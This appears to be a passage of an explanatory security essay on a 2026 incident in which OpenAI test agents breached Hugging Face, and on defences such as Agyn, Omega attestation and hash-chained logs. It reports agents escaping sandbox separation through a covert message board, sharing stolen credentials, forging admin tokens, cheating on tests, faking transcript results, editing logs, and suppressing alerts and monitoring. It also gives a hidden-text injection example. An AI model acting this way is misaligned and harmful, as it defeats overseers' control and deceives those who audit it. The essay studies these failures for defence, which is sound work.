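Users of the platform mainly needed to know whether the intruder had changed the models and datasets they download. Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it said were "verified clean".

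After a break-in, a platform can check for tampering by comparing the hash of every public file with a hash recorded beforehand, provided the intruder could not reach the record. It can also rebuild its software packages from source code it trusts and see whether they match the existing ones. For files that have legitimately changed since the break-in, it can look up which account made each change and ask the owner. It can also search its logs for anything written using the stolen credentials.

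Hash comparisons show conclusively whether files that should have stayed the same were altered. Searching accounts and logs is less conclusive. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes, and shared them with other agents. A change made with one of these credentials looks like the owner's own edit. OpenAI also says that agents put stolen data into public dataset repositories. This need not contradict Hugging Face, since adding a file is different from altering someone's existing one, but it shows that the agents could write to the public part of the site.

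How much a clean search is worth depends on how likely it was to find something. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the intruder altered a file, and *d* the chance that the search would reveal it. If the search finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the remaining chance is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at 10%, a thorough hash comparison that would catch 95% of alterations brings the chance down to about 0.6%. A search of patchy logs that would catch 30% only brings it down to about 7%. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has published an estimate of *d* for Hugging Face.)

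Hugging Face's investigators had AI agents read more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. But skybrian's forum post, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later account as covering the actions "that we were able to recover". Checking file hashes cannot show that nobody read or copied a file, because reading a file leaves its hash unchanged.

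OpenAI's report describes one attempt to change Hugging Face's software. On 13 July, agents modified a private code repository and proposed merging the change, which triggered an automatic test run. Nobody merged it, and it never reached a release. This fits Hugging Face's finding that its packages were clean.

### The agents' message board

The agents in these tests were supposed to work alone, each in its own sandbox. The only thing they had in common was a store for installing software packages, and OpenAI had given them a shared login for it. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another there. The login let them do this without exploiting a security flaw.

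*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They shared credentials and working techniques, so a discovery by one agent was soon available to hundreds.

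Separation had already failed before anyone attacked Hugging Face. If one agent can change something that another can see, the two can communicate, however well each is sandboxed. Because the agents also shared a login, OpenAI had no simple way to cut off one without cutting off all of them. Giving each agent its own login, with permission to read packages but not to write anything, would have removed the easiest channel, though others might have remained. OpenAI withdrew the shared login in early July, after heavy use had crashed the store, and within days the agents had found another way to leave notes in it.

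A shared store can also spread altered software. One agent replaced a trusted container image in the store with its own version under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the replacement. Pinning the image to its hash would have prevented jobs from running the altered version.

OpenAI's staff had noticed the message board on 27 June and decided that they did not need to stop the test. The company has since disabled 311 areas of the store that agents used for messages, removed the store from that research environment, and announced broader changes:

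- risky code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines;
- two independent layers of network controls surround those sandboxes, so that one failure does not open the way out;
- outgoing connections may go only to approved destinations, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services;
- monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

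These measures, especially the attention to shared services, address the right weaknesses, but it is harder to say whether they work. OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood Research did not assess the safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

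California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents in testing but had publicly disclosed 27. The state still has to prove its allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

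### Agyn's network of identified agents

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform that trusts no agent merely because it runs inside the company's network. Suppose the manager sends the purchasing agent a message:

1. The platform starts a new instance of the agent for that manager and that conversation, and issues it a certificate of its own.
2. When the agent contacts a platform service, the two authenticate each other by mutual TLS before any of the service's application code runs.
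3. Network rules allow the connection only if somebody has explicitly permitted that agent to use that service. Everything else is blocked by default.
4. A gateway passes the agent's identity along with the request, so that services further down the line know which agent is asking.
5. After five idle minutes, the platform shuts the instance down and deletes its network identity. The agent's saved files remain for next time.

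Agyn also puts each MCP server in a separate container and gives passwords and keys only to the container that needs them. The finance system's password would normally be kept in the finance tool's container and never passed to the purchasing agent's model.

Benkovich and Valkov go further and say that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. That depends on careful permissions and on containers the model cannot escape. A compromised model can also still misuse the tools it is allowed to use, for example by having the finance tool pay the wrong account. Identities alone would not have prevented OpenAI's message board either. If the rules had let every agent write to the package store, the notes would still have got through, labelled with the agents that wrote them.

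Saved files are another gap, since a false note in them remains after the instance that wrote it is gone. Benkovich and Valkov list finer connection rules, firm spending caps and wider coverage of the permission system as unfinished. They compare Agyn's features with those of four rival platforms but report no attacks on it, so the case for Agyn is based on its design.

### Omega and confidential computing

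Sandboxes, network rules and separate identities do not protect against a dishonest platform operator. On an ordinary cloud server, the operator's software can read the memory of every virtual machine, including the purchasing agent's prompts and the quotes it has received. Confidential computing prevents this by giving a whole virtual machine the kind of hardware protection that AEGIS gives a router's program. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so an administrator, or someone who has hacked the administrator's account, sees only scrambled data.

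*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system built on this technology. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, because giving each agent its own would be slow and expensive. Inside the machine, the processor enforces three levels of privilege: a small monitor at the top, the platform's software below it, and the agents and models at the bottom. Agents cannot access the levels above them, and the platform keeps their memory separate. Omega also extends the encryption to the graphics processor that runs the model.

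The purchasing company also needs to know that it is really talking to Omega and not to an imitation that records everything. It finds out by attestation, in which the hardware vouches for the software, as in AEGIS:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The hashes together form a measurement *M*.
2. The company sends a random number *n*, which it has never used before.
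3. The machine creates a key pair for the connection, and the processor signs a report: *r* = Sign(*sk*, *M* ‖ *n* ‖ H(*pk*)). Here *sk* is a private key built into the hardware and *pk* is the new public key.
4. The company verifies the signature, checks that *n* is its own number, and compares *M* with the measurement of the version it trusts.
5. The two sides use *pk* to set up an encrypted connection.

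The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. Including the key's hash ties the report to this connection, so an impostor cannot pass off a genuine machine's report with a key of its own. The formula leaves out the graphics processor's separate report. Omega later also attests the agent, the model and the result, reusing the platform's measurements to save time. Bodea and colleagues verified the protocol with an automated prover, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works.

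Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is safe. Omega therefore adds rules that the platform enforces outside the agent. In one example, an agent reads in hidden text that guitars must be bought in pairs, but a rule limiting the agent to one purchase blocks the second order.

The privacy costs some speed:

| Omega compared with | Time per step of a task | Start-up of an agent |
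|---|---|---|
| Containers | 36% longer on average | 3.3 times as long |
| Ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer on average | 65 times faster |
| One confidential virtual machine per agent | 5% to 20% shorter | 181 times faster |

The tested prototype lacked the privilege levels and the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the complete system. The figures also exclude attestation. Measuring the platform, model and agent took about 25 seconds in total. Omega can save and reuse most of those results, after which each request adds about 0.2 seconds.

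The missing privilege levels matter more for security than for speed. In the Dialogflow flaw, an agent's code overwrote one of the platform's files, which privilege levels are meant to prevent. Encrypting memory against the operator would not have helped, because the attacker's code would have been running inside the encrypted memory.

By design, Omega does not defend against:

- physical attacks on the hardware;
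- side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from clues such as timing or patterns of memory use;
- denial of service, since the operator can always switch the machine off;
- a component that passes attestation and is compromised later.

### Tamper-evident logs

Omega keeps a log of what each agent does, in a form that reveals later changes. The usual building block is a hash chain. Suppose the purchasing agent's log has three entries:

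- *e*₁: the manager approves up to €3,000
- *e*₂: the agent orders 20 chairs for €2,940
- *e*₃: the agent pays €2,940 to the supplier

The logging program computes a hash for each entry that also covers the hash before it:

*h*₁ = H(*e*₁)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂)

*h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃)

An auditor needs to keep only *h*₃. If somebody changes the order in *e*₂ to ten chairs, *h*₂ and *h*₃ both change. Deleting *e*₂ or swapping two entries has the same effect.

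The chain contains no secret, so an intruder who can rewrite the log can change *e*₂ and recompute everything after it. Keeping *h*₃ somewhere the intruder cannot reach, or signing it, protects the log. A signature helps only if the agents cannot obtain the signing key. OpenAI's agents obtained the key that its package store used to sign administrators' login tokens, and forged tokens that the store accepted. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and forged tokens again. If that key had also been used to sign the logs, the agents could have rewritten the logs too.

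The key should therefore be kept in a separate service that adds new entries, signs the result and refuses to sign a second version of an old entry. The intruder could still delete *e*₃ and present the first two entries with the valid old signature on *h*₂. Omega detects such rollbacks in its stored records by numbering the records with a trusted counter that only goes up.

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. In the OpenAI tests, agents learned to make a transcript show a false result for a command. Greenblatt reports such fakes in more than 7% of the transcripts examined, though all the fakes found were trials that were easy to notice. The agents also edited some logs they could access, but the investigators did not see them alter the master record. The logging program therefore has to observe each action from outside the agent rather than rely on what the agent reports.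 It also has to record the right events. A hash chain could not have revealed the overwritten file in Dialogflow, because the overwrite was never recorded in the customers' logs.
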